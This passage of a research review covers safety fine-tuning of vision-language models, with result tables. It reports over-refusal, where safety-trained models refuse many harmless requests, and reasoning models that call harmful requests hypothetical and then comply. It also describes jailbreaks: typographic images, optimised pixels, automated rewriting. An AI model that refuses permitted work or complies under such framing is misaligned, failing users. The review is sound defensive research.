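Text-only training had no effect on requests with a graph. Training with graphs reduced harmful attempts both with and without a graph, but the model then refused three-quarters of harmless text-only tasks. It had become more cautious on text without learning to tell harmful text requests from harmless ones. The failure of text-only training also limits the explanation based on Zong and colleagues' ordinary image examples, because that run apparently included no graphs with helpful answers. The model may already have learned to answer requests with graphs from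 its earlier training on them.

These comparisons mostly involve older or specialised models. *Text2VLM* (2025) also tested LLaVA and another VLM, VILA, and found that both refused harmful prompts less often when part of the text was placed in an image. The drop was largest for medical prompts. On the other datasets, the models already refused too few of the text versions, so their refusal rates had less room to fall.

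### Questions and pointing requests

Safety can also fail to transfer when only the form of the answer changes. Many recent VLMs can reply with the coordinates of a point or a box in the image. Robots and screen-control programs can act on those coordinates without anyone reading them first.

Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Each pair poses the same request once as a question and once as an instruction to mark something in the image. In one pair, the image shows a visibly divided neighbourhood and the request is to identify the group that uses drugs. When asked the question, Qwen3-VL-8B replied that the image gave no evidence, but when asked for a location, it drew a box around some of the people.

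The pairs come from VLSU (direct harm), BBQ-V (stereotypes) and Asimov-2.0 (robot safety). The table gives the share of requests in each form that each model refused.

| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, as questions | 93.6% | 56.8% | 45.3% | 78.0% | 41.0% | 62.9% |
| Direct harm, as pointing | 74.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 3.9% | 19.4% |
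| Stereotypes, as questions | 88.9% | 73.4% | 42.3% | 88.8% | 86.1% | 75.9% |
| Stereotypes, as pointing | 40.9% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| Robot safety, as questions | 86.0% | 27.4% | 39.6% | 45.7% | 20.1% | 43.8% |
| Robot safety, as pointing | 39.6% | 3.7% | 12.2% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 12.7% |

In every category, every model refused pointing requests less often than the matching questions. The average gap was 44 percentage points for direct harm, 59 for stereotypes and 31 for robot safety, where models refused fewer of the questions to begin with. Even when a robot request would have led to someone being hurt, Qwen3-VL refused 91.7% of the questions but only 2.8% of the matching pointing requests. The team ran Claude and Gemini with reasoning turned off, so the figures for those two may not apply when reasoning is on.

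VisionReasoner always writes out its reasoning first, and this did not help. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the time, but it then marked someone in more than 99% of cases.

One possible cause is that a coordinate format gives the model no way to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues tested this by adding a system prompt that told models to refuse dangerous requests and let them return dummy coordinates when they did. On direct harm, Qwen3-VL's pointing refusals rose from 9.7% to 39.5%, still far below its rate for questions. On stereotypes, they fell slightly, from 15.0% to 11.8%. The same prompt made the model refuse 43.7% of harmless questions on VLSU subjects, up from none. The format was therefore part of the problem for some requests, but the model still did not refuse reliably when given a way to do so.

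### Training on pointing refusals

Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL and VisionReasoner. Each training mix had 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests with helpful answers, and 1,548 capability examples that ask the model to locate ordinary objects. Most of the refusals were responses to pointing requests. They trained only the language model and left the image encoder and projector unchanged.

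After fine-tuning on 120 refusals, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for pointing requests rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on direct harm and from 15.0% to 92.8% on stereotypes. On the robot requests, which were absent from training, it rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. The robot requests it still failed to refuse mostly involved damage to the robot or to property, and it refused 97.2% of those that would hurt people. VisionReasoner improved about as much. All the fine-tuned models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests on the two subjects covered in training.

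The team retrained Qwen3-VL with parts of the mix removed to find out which data was responsible. The last column, PointArena, measures how often the model correctly locates ordinary targets.

| Training data | Refusal examples | Pointing refused: direct harm | Pointing refused: stereotypes | Pointing refused: robot | Questions refused: direct harm | Harmless MOSSBench prompts refused | PointArena |
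|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 15.3% | 65.5% |
| Full mix | 120 | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 92.9% | 24.7% | 65.4% |
| Safety data as questions only | 20 | 1.8% | 0% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 27.3% | 65.9% |
| Safety data as pointing only | 100 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| No harmless requests | 120 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 65.1% |
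| No capability examples | 120 | 96.1% | 92.2% | 74.4% | 92.3% | 26.3% | 66.7% |
| No answers with coordinates | 120 | 100% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 88.9% | 30.3% | 6.7% |
| Direct harm only | 70 | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% | 89.8% | 26.3% | 66.3% |
| Stereotypes only | 50 | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% | 81.5% | 26.3% | 66.1% |

Training on refusals of questions did not transfer to pointing requests. The model refused between 0% and 3% of pointing requests afterward, fewer than before. Training on refusals of pointing requests made the model refuse more questions and more pointing requests.

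Part of that second effect was general caution, since the model trained only on pointing safety data refused 55% of the harmless MOSSBench prompts. It had seen no harmless questions in training, and the harmless pointing requests evidently did not make up for that. Another version of Qwen3-VL, trained on 300 pointing refusals and 1,000 harmless questions, refused only 27% of the MOSSBench prompts. Its training data also contained no refusals of questions, yet it refused 88.4% of the harmful robot questions, up from 45.7%. Pointing refusals can therefore increase refusals of harmful questions without such a large rise in over-refusal.

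The comparison between the two forms is not entirely fair, because the question-only run had 20 refusals and the pointing-only run had 100. Shayegani and colleagues argue that a shortage of data cannot fully explain the lack of transfer, since 20 refusals were enough to make the model refuse more questions. That is reasonable, but 100 question refusals might still have had some effect on pointing. The 20 refusals also concerned only direct harm, while the 100 included stereotypes, and the question-only run had 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 400 in the pointing-only run.

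The capability examples probably caused pointing refusals to fall below their original level, since a shortage of refusals would not explain that drop. In the question-only run, these examples were the only pointing requests, and their target answers always gave a location, so the model learned to point whenever asked. In the run without coordinates, every pointing request in training was harmful and every target answer to one was a refusal. The model then refused all the harmless pointing requests in both control sets, while its refusals on MOSSBench, which asks ordinary questions, rose only to 30.3%. In each run, the model used the request for a location as a cue for how to respond, whatever the content. A run with question refusals and no capability examples would show how much of the failed transfer comes from learning this cue.

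The model trained without harmless requests had the same weakness that Zong and colleagues found when they trained on VLGuard alone. It refused every harmless stereotype control, but its PointArena score hardly changed. The capability examples were unnecessary as long as the mix included harmless pointing requests with correct answers. Without either kind of example, the model almost stopped locating objects, and its near-perfect refusal rates partly reflect empty answers, which the judge counted as refusals. When the training refusals kept the coordinate format, with a dummy box beside the written refusal, PointArena recovered to 52.5%, but the model still refused nearly all harmless pointing requests.

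Safety training transferred better across subjects than across output formats. Training on direct harm alone raised the refusal rate on pointing requests involving stereotypes to 73.4%, and training on stereotypes alone raised the rate on those involving direct harm to 78.5%. On the robot requests, training on direct harm alone did better than training on the full mix, as it had with questions.

The models' internal activations fit these results. Shayegani and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless text prompts. Before training, activations for harmful pointing requests were closer to the harmless end of this direction than those for the matching questions. After training, they moved towards the harmful end, while activations for harmless requests changed little. The encoder and projector had not changed, so the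 language model must have learned to respond differently to the same image features. The team did not test whether altering the activations changed refusals, so the shift may not have caused the change in behaviour.

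## What red-teaming and adversarial examples add

Training on Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset stopped LLaVA-1.5 from answering FigStep prompts, but images optimised against the model's new weights could still make it give abusive answers. Developers try to fix such weaknesses by training models on attacks.

The term "adversarial data" covers several practices. Red-teaming prompts are designed to expose failures of any kind, and many call for a careful answer instead of a refusal. Collected jailbreaks use methods, such as role play, that have already got past some model's refusals. Developers can add both to the training mix as fixed datasets. In adversarial training, an algorithm instead alters images (and sometimes text) during training to exploit the model's current weights, so the examples change as the model does.

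### Red-teaming data for LLaVA-1.5

*Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced RTVLM, an early red-teaming dataset for VLMs with 5,200 image-question pairs. Only 1,000 concern safety in the narrow sense, such as jailbreaks written into images. Another 2,000 test whether a model treats people of different races and genders alike, 400 ask for personal information, and 1,800 are designed to mislead the model. One misleading example pairs a question about Ed Sheeran's citizenship with a picture of the American flag. Each example is labeled with the right response: answer, answer with caution, or refuse.

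The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,600 examples, 400 from each of the four areas, with target answers written by GPT-4V. They repeated this with a version of LLaVA already trained on ShareGPT4V, a set of images with detailed GPT-4V descriptions. In the table, MMHal measures how well a model avoids inventing details, and MMBench measures general ability.

| Model | RTVLM score (0–10) | MMHal | MMBench |
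|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.27 | 2.30 | 64.3 |
| With red-teaming data | 6.88 | 2.55 | 66.8 |
| With ShareGPT4V | 6.25 | 2.28 | 71.9 |
| With both | 6.81 | 2.59 | 71.2 |

The red-teaming data raised the RTVLM score by about 10% and had little effect on general ability. ShareGPT4V, which is ordinary training data, did the opposite, so adding more ordinary data did not substitute for red-teaming data.

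The gain is hard to interpret, though. GPT-4V both wrote the training answers and graded the test, so a model could score better by imitating its grader's style. The test had only 100 examples. Li and colleagues report a single average for the tuned models, which doesn't show whether they resisted more jailbreaks or were harder to mislead with a flag. RTVLM has only 400 privacy examples, so if all of them went into training, the test had none. Li and colleagues also didn't test separately for over-refusal.

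### Narrow and varied jailbreak data

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues compared training on a narrow set of jailbreaks with training on a varied one. Besides testing textual unlearning, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to give a stock refusal to prompts from either FigStep, where every prompt is typographic, or JailbreakV, which draws on eight sources. They also tried unlearning with the FigStep prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured with Llama Guard.

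| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | Small JailbreakV | Harmful text requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | 16.2% |
| Refusals of FigStep prompts | 61.1% | 38.2% | 15.1% |
| Refusals of JailbreakV prompts | 7.9% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Unlearning on FigStep prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 11.1% |

Training on FigStep refusals left the attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces at 61.1%, while training on JailbreakV refusals reduced it to 7.9%. LLaVA-1.6 showed the same pattern, going from 54.9% before training to 53.3% with FigStep refusals and 4.9% with JailbreakV refusals. One likely reason is that the model learned to refuse FigStep's layout, a risk that also applied to the medical refusals.

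Variety may not explain the whole difference, because FigStep has 500 prompts and JailbreakV has 28,000, so the varied set could also supply far more examples. Training on equal-sized samples from each would separate the two effects. The training objective also mattered. Unlearning on the same narrow prompts cut the ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces to less than half of what it was after training on refusals.

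On the small JailbreakV test, phrase matching found a refusal in every answer from the JailbreakV model, but Llama Guard classified 19 of the 280 answers (6.8%) as harmful. Llama Guard probably misclassified some of these, a problem Chakraborty and colleagues also noticed elsewhere. In others, the model may have given a stock refusal and then complied.

Developers can also generate jailbreaks automatically. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this for text-only reasoning models. An attacking model rewrote each of 1,000 harmful requests until it got past DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model. DeepSeek then explained what was hidden in the prompt and refused it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the results had an average ASR of 6.7% on four tests, down from 66.7%, and its average on five ability tests stayed at about 65%. Training on STAR-1, the dataset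 that supplied the original requests, lowered the ASR only to 46.9% and reduced the ability score to 57.4%.

The comparison suggests that rewriting the requests into working jailbreaks makes them more useful for training, but it can't show how much because the two datasets also have different target answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as attacker, target and scorer, so the prompts reflect one model's weaknesses, though training on them did help a different model.

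### Hard prompts and over-refusal

A large jailbreak collection contains many prompts that a given model already refuses. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) looked for the prompts worth training on, again with text-only models. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each. Three safety classifiers labeled every answer, and a prompt's hardness was the share of its answers that at least two classifiers labeled harmful.

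The model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts, so it had nothing to learn from them. It failed every time on 5 others, so there was no safe answer to use as a training target. For each of the remaining 2,388, the team picked one of the model's own safe answers as the target. They trained one version of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half.

Both versions became much more resistant to attack, but they also began refusing harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, such as an ordinary request inside a long role-play scenario. To fix this, Gupta and colleagues alternated each adversarial prompt with a harmless one in the same style, paired with a helpful answer from the model itself. In the table, WJ stands for WildJailbreak and WGM for WildGuardMix, another collection of prompts.

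| Training of the 8B model | ASR, WJ | ASR, WGM | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused, WJ | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused, WGM | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
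| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training only on adversarial data cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts rose from about 21% to between 74% and 84%. Training on the same number of plain harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the adversarial data caused most of the rise. A 3-billion-parameter model refused even more of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, between 90% and 94%.

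Mixing in harmless prompts repaired part of the damage. Gupta and colleagues say that the mixed models' attack success rates (ASR) remained well below the original model's on all the safety tests, but their figures for the 8B model on WildGuardMix don't support this. With mixing, the model trained on the hardest half of the data had an ASR of 2.9%, barely below the original 3.2%, and the model trained on a random half had a higher ASR of 4.4%. Mixing gave up nearly all the added safety on that test, yet the models still refused harmless jailbreak-like prompts far more often than the original 20.2%, at 39.8% for the random half and 51.2% for the hardest.

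The results on WildJailbreak are more encouraging. Training on the random half with mixing prevented 3.6 harmful answers per 100 attacks and added 7.6 refusals per 100 harmless lookalikes. Training on the hardest half prevented 6.4 harmful answers and added 26.6 refusals. Choosing the hardest prompts therefore isn't obviously better, because the extra safety came with more refusals of harmless prompts.

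Unlike LLaVA, these Llama models had already learned to refuse most attacks, so the exact numbers may not apply to VLMs, though the side effect could well occur in them too. The RTVLM and JailbreakV experiments did not test harmless prompts that look like attacks, so their gains may have come with a similar side effect.

### How adversarial training works

None of the data above covers images with optimised pixels, which people cannot produce by hand. Adversarial training starts from a prompt with a known right answer and has an algorithm find the change to the image that makes this answer least likely. For an image $x$, a request $q$ and a target answer $a$, the objective is

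$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,a)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, q,\, a)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\delta$ the change to the pixels. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. A common value is 8/255, which means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, moves by more than 8. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice, training alternates between them:

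1. Take a batch of images and requests with their target answers, which are refusals if the requests are harmful.
2. Hold the weights fixed and change the images in small steps that increase the loss, staying within the limit $\varepsilon$.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and update the weights so that the target answers become more likely.
4. Train on some unaltered harmless examples as well, to preserve helpfulness.
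5. Repeat with the next batch, searching for new changes against the updated weights.

The inner search adds computation to training. With ten steps, the model processes each adversarial batch about eleven times instead of once. The search also finds only approximate maxima, so a model can learn to resist the attacks it finds and still fail against those found by a better search.

### Preference training on altered images

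Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, applied the method to preference pairs. They used 200 harmful prompts with images and 500 ordinary LLaVA examples. Their inner search looks for the image change $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful answer $a^-$ most likely. The model then learns to prefer the safe answer $a^+$ despite the change:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a^{+}\mid x+\delta^*, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid x, q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a^{-}\mid x+\delta^*, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid x, q)}\right)$$

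Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to a fixed reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Ordinary preference training uses the original model as the reference. Weng and colleagues first train the reference on altered images too, so that the model doesn't stay close to a reference that is easy to attack.

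The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first four columns are ASRs, and the last two are scores for general ability.

| Training | One optimised image for all requests | A separate optimised image per request | Typographic | Text jailbreak with a picture | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 84.0% | 22.2% | 42.0% | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0% | 76.0% | 0.5% | 27.1% | 28.6 | 53.6 |
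| Preference pairs | 12.0% | 33.0% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| Preference pairs, altered images | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 24.2 | 48.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated failures on typographic prompts, but the attack success rate was still 76.0% when the attacker optimised a separate image for each request. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.5%. This is the clearest evidence that training on altered images gives a VLM robustness that ordinary safety data does not.

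Changes in the model's internal vectors may explain this. In the original LLaVA, an optimised image moved the vector of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. After adversarial training, the vector stayed closer to those of other harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning did not have this effect.

The model's general ability declined. Its LLaVA-Bench score fell by 11.3 points, and it also lost about half that much with supervised fine-tuning. Most of the drop on MM-Vet came from the adversarial part. The score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, rose by a point, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the decline. Weng and colleagues suspect that the model became too cautious with harmless questions.

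A lighter version kept the original reference model and altered only the images in the preference loss. Attacks that used a separate image for each request succeeded against it 8.5% of the time, and it scored 28.9 on MM-Vet and 51.6 on LLaVA-Bench. This version may be the better compromise for many uses.

Training on altered images protected less completely against attacks in the wording. For LLaVA-1.6, the full method cut the ASR on text jailbreaks with a picture from 56.2% to 8.4%, but the lighter one cut it only to 21.3%. The tests with optimised images were also fairly similar to the training data, since the harmful requests in both came from HarmBench, a standard collection. Weng and colleagues used only one kind of search to alter the training images and left others for future work.

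### Altering images and text together

In their survey of multimodal threats, Li and colleagues argue that defenders can no longer assume they know which kind of input an attacker has tampered with. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore altered both images and text in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (later *E²AT*). They paired 520 harmful questions with altered photographs and added optimised strings to the text. They then trained the projector and the language model on these examples and ordinary instruction data.

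Part of the training teaches the projector to give an altered image nearly the same vectors as the original. The rest combines the loss on attacks with the loss on ordinary examples, giving more weight to whichever has recently been higher. In effect, the weight $\lambda$ between safety and benign data changes during training, so the developer does not have to choose it.

The table compares the result for LLaVA-1.5-7B with that of a released model trained on VLGuard. All the tests come from JailbreakV, and the first three columns show different kinds of text jailbreak.

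| Training | Logic | Persuasion | Templates | FigStep | Related generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25% | 69% | 36% | 32% |
| VLGuard | 5% | 1% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 0% | 1% | 8% | 18% | 0% |

Adversarial training was much better than training on VLGuard against jailbreak templates but worse against typographic images. Neither set of examples covered every attack, so combining them would be an obvious next experiment.

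The image results are uncertain because another table in the paper gives different figures for what appears to be the same training, with an ASR of 7% on FigStep and 27% on related generated images. The two tables' figures for text jailbreaks are closer. Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA but fell for two other VLMs, by 0.7 points for Bunny and 3.5 for mPLUG-Owl2.

Lu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Three such attacks succeeded in 68 to 100 of 100 attempts against the original LLaVA and in 2 to 8 against the trained model. This is stronger evidence than a fixed test set can provide, although one of the attacks used the same text search as the training.

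Smaller runs on Bunny suggest that the altered images accounted for most of the improvement. Average ASR was 7% after training with only the images altered and 27% with only the text altered, the same as with no training. The text-only result is surprising because those runs still trained the model to refuse harmful questions, but each result comes from a single short run. The comparison also lacks a version with the same 520 questions left unaltered. VLGuard shows that training on ordinary refusals can substantially improve robustness, so some of the improvement attributed to adversarial training may come from the refusals.

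### Robust image encoders

Developers can also apply adversarial training to the image encoder before they build the VLM. This requires only pictures with labels or captions, not harmful requests. The encoder learns, for example, to recognise a dog even after an attacker has altered the photograph.

Some methods, such as FARE, briefly fine-tune CLIP on altered images while keeping its vectors close to the original ones, so that the new encoder fits into an existing VLM. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead trained LLaVA around encoders that had already been adversarially trained on web-scale collections of captioned images. The table compares the results on captioning, scored by similarity to human captions, and on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. The attack changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255.

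| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1% | 0% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Largest robust encoder | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3% | 14.5% |

With the standard encoder, captions became almost useless under attack. The largest robust encoder kept more than two-thirds of its clean caption score, but it correctly answered only 24.3% of questions about text in unaltered images, compared with 44.1% for the standard encoder. That drop would be a serious problem for a VLM that reads receipts.

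A VLM that reads text in images poorly could also look safer than it is, because it cannot follow a harmful instruction that it cannot read. When Lu and colleagues fitted mPLUG-Owl2 with a robust encoder, its attack success rate (ASR) on FigStep fell from 32% to 4%, though LLaVA's fell only from 36% to 34%. Testing the model on harmless text in the same layout would show whether it had become safer or just worse at reading.

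The choice of pretraining data strongly affects whether robustness carries over to a VLM. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared encoders trained on altered web images with captions against encoders trained only on altered, labelled images from ImageNet. The caption-trained encoders kept much more of their robustness when their vectors were mapped into CLIP's vector space. Scale and language both seem to help, but this comparison can't separate their effects because the caption-trained encoders had both more data and captions.

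The same paper reports that adversarial training of a complete LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images. With a robust encoder, the same training raised accuracy on questions about attacked images by 4.3%. This seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues, who got an attack success rate of almost zero from a LLaVA that started with standard CLIP.

A model has to recover what an altered picture shows in order to describe it, but it may be able to refuse a harmful request accompanied by such a picture just by reading the typed request and ignoring the image. A VLM could therefore learn to refuse under attack while still easily misreading altered images. That would not be enough for compositional harm, where the model has to interpret the picture to detect the danger.

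In the 2026 paper, robust encoders still substantially reduced toxic answers to harmful prompts with optimised images, without any training on jailbreaks. Another defence tested in the paper needs no training and applies strong random transformations to each image before it reaches the model. This raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance on attacked images from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker in that test did not know about the transformations, so one who did might get around them.

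The VLMs in these attack experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Current models start with more safety training and different encoders, so their gains and losses may differ.

### What developers disclose

The 2024 RTVLM paper identifies GPT-4V as the only VLM then known to have been aligned by its developer using red-teaming. Aneja and colleagues' 2026 report on Phi-4-reasoning-vision names VLGuard and WildGuard as sources of training data. Gupta and colleagues report that WildGuard's prompts include many adversarial ones, so Phi-4-reasoning-vision probably trained on some text jailbreaks. VLGuard adds harmful images, but none with adversarially optimised pixels.

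Outsiders cannot tell from these names how much of the training was adversarial. To judge the mix, they would need to know how many attack examples and how many harmless prompts in the same style were used, and whether the safety tests used the same kinds of attack as the training data.

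## What the target answers should say

A target answer that declines a request can be one fixed sentence or a careful explanation. When Wang, Guan and colleagues replaced the explanations in VLGuard's refusals with a fixed sentence, safety hardly changed, but models trained on nearly every version of their data scored close to perfect. Harder tests show larger effects, especially on harmless requests.

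Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a wild mushroom and asks how to cook it. The request is innocent, but some deadly mushrooms look like edible ones. The table shows four forms of target answer.

| Form | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | "I'm sorry, I can't recommend cooking this. Some deadly species look very similar, and a photograph isn't enough to tell them apart." |
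| Reasoning before the answer | "The picture shows a pale mushroom with a ring on its stem. The user plans to eat it. Several poisonous species fit this description." A warning follows. |
| Preference pair | Better: the refusal with reasons. Worse: "Slice it and fry it in butter for five minutes." |

Both refusals open with the same words whatever the picture shows, so a model can learn to produce those words while making little use of the image. It has to use the image to predict the words about the pale cap and the ring. Experiments that change the form of an answer usually also change its length, which changes how much weight the answer has in training.

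### The same prompts with different answers

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept VLGuard's prompts and rewrote its 2,000 refusals. The original refusals usually explain the problem, but most begin with an apology. To replace them, InternVL2.5-78B, a large VLM, first analysed why each input was unsafe and then gave a safe response. The 1,000 harmless examples kept their helpful answers.

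The team fine-tuned the smaller InternVL2.5-8B on each version with the same learning rate and number of passes, so this comparison isolates the effect of the answers. Both versions cut the ASR on FigStep from 38.8% to below 1%. Their results differed on MSSBench, where a model should help in safe scenes and warn or decline in unsafe ones.

| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | Safe scenes correct | Unsafe scenes correct | Average |
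|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard, original answers | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard, reasoning first | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |

The averages after training are almost identical. Reasoned answers made the model much more helpful in safe scenes and much less careful in unsafe ones, but no better overall at telling the two apart. The test may understate the benefit of reasoned answers, because it marks some helpful answers wrong for including a warning. One such answer, from a related model, gave tips on a tennis grip and added that the child in the picture should wear protective gear.

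The model trained on the original answers evidently learned to refuse when it saw any image. It refused 42.5% of the harmless questions when they came with their own images and 48.7% when they came with a blank white one.

On Qwen2-VL-7B, reasoned answers also preserved general ability much better. The model trained on them scored 61.8% on MMT-Bench, a test with several images per question, compared with 45.8% for the model trained on the original answers. But Ding and colleagues took the model trained on the original answers from another team's release, so its training settings may also have differed. With InternVL2.5-8B, where the settings matched, the gap was only one point.

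They also tested MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both versions of the training data included reasoning, and only the final answers differed. The model got 78.7% of safe scenes right when trained on VLGuard's original refusals and 97.7% when trained on the rewritten answers. Accuracy on unsafe scenes was about the same, at 30.3% and 28.7%. Putting reasoning before the refusals therefore didn't cancel their effect.

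### Multi-Image Safety

Ding and colleagues then built a new dataset, Multi-Image Safety (MIS), in which each question links two pictures. For example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately, but a question that combines them can imply secret filming. Language models wrote the questions, an image generator made the pictures, and human experts and GPT-4o filtered the results. This produced about 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test examples.

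InternVL2.5-78B wrote the target answers. Its instructions were to identify what both images showed, work out the risk the question created, and then respond safely. The training mix also had 500 ordinary examples, about 11% of the total. The table gives the results for InternVL2.5-8B.

| Test | Before | Text-only refusals | VLGuard, reasoning first | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, ASR | 38.8% | 30.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
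| MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 15.6% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Small JailbreakV, ASR | 18.6% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| SIUO, safe answers | 24.9% | 20.6% | 64.2% | 71.3% |

On MIS's own test set, the ASR fell from 80.1% to 0.2% on the easier examples and from 84.5% to 0.2% on the harder ones. Against the other attacks, MIS did barely better than the rewritten VLGuard. Its advantage on SIUO was about 12 of 167 cases. The two datasets use the same style of answer, so this comparison mainly reflects the prompts, the pictures and the larger number of unsafe examples. MIS also took some of its harmful themes from MM-SafetyBench, so that test is less independent.

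A further experiment kept the MIS prompts and pictures and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to open with "I'm sorry".

| MIS answers | MIS, easier examples, ASR | SIUO, safe answers | MSSBench, safe scenes | MSSBench, unsafe scenes | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 0.2% | 71.3% | 87.7% | 40.0% | 61.3 |
| Opening with "I'm sorry" | 0% | 68.3% | 43.7% | 72.7% | 59.9 |

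With the apology, scores fell 44 points in safe scenes and rose 33 points in unsafe ones. The fine-tuning loss probably explains this. If every safe answer starts with the same words, training makes those words more likely after almost any picture, and a model that has begun to apologise usually goes on to refuse. GPT-4o may have changed more than the opening, so the two-word apology may not be the only cause.

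MIS training raised InternVL2.5-8B's average on five general benchmarks from 60.47 to 61.30, which Ding and colleagues credit to the visual reasoning in the safety answers. However, the average was only 60.53 without the 500 ordinary examples, so nearly all the gain depended on them. Two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, MuirBench, which tests understanding of several images. A fairer conclusion is that this safety data did not measurably harm general ability.

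The training also raised the refusal rate on harmless MOSSBench prompts from 5.7% to 20.3%, though this was well below the 87.3% for VLGuard.

Prompting Qwen2-VL-7B to reason was less effective than training it on MIS. Its attack success rate (ASR) on the easier MIS examples was 90.0%, and rose to 95.9% when the prompt told it to think step by step. Telling it to assess safety first lowered the rate to 70.6%, while training on MIS lowered it to 1.7%.

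### Safety reasoning for reasoning models

Models that reason by default are not necessarily safer. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven of them and compared seven with the models they were built from. Across three jailbreak tests, the attack success rate (ASR) was on average 11.5 points higher for the reasoning versions. Some recognised a harmful request, described it as educational or hypothetical, and then complied. Compositional harm was a partial exception. On SIUO, the reasoning version of Kimi-VL gave safe answers 35.9% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the original.

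Lou and colleagues built training data to make this reasoning more useful. They selected prompts from VLGuard and SPA-VL and had a VLM describe each picture. They then gave DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, the description, the question, the existing answer and safety rules for that kind of harm, and had it write the reasoning that should precede the answer. Another model and human annotators removed poor examples, including those whose reasoning contradicted the answer.

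The resulting dataset has 4,394 examples. The team lists 977 as safe, but the categories add up to 4,394 only if those 977 are counted twice, probably because each VLGuard image came with both a harmless and a harmful question.

They trained two reasoning models on the full data and on a version with the reasoning removed. The prompts and final answers stayed the same, so this comparison also isolates the effect of the target's form.

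| Model and training | FigStep ASR | MM-SafetyBench ASR | SIUO safety | MSSBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, none | 72.2% | 79.6% | 17.3% | 48.9% |
| R1-Onevision, answers only | 20.8% | 16.4% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| R1-Onevision, reasoning and answers | 15.8% | 21.8% | 71.3% | 66.3% |
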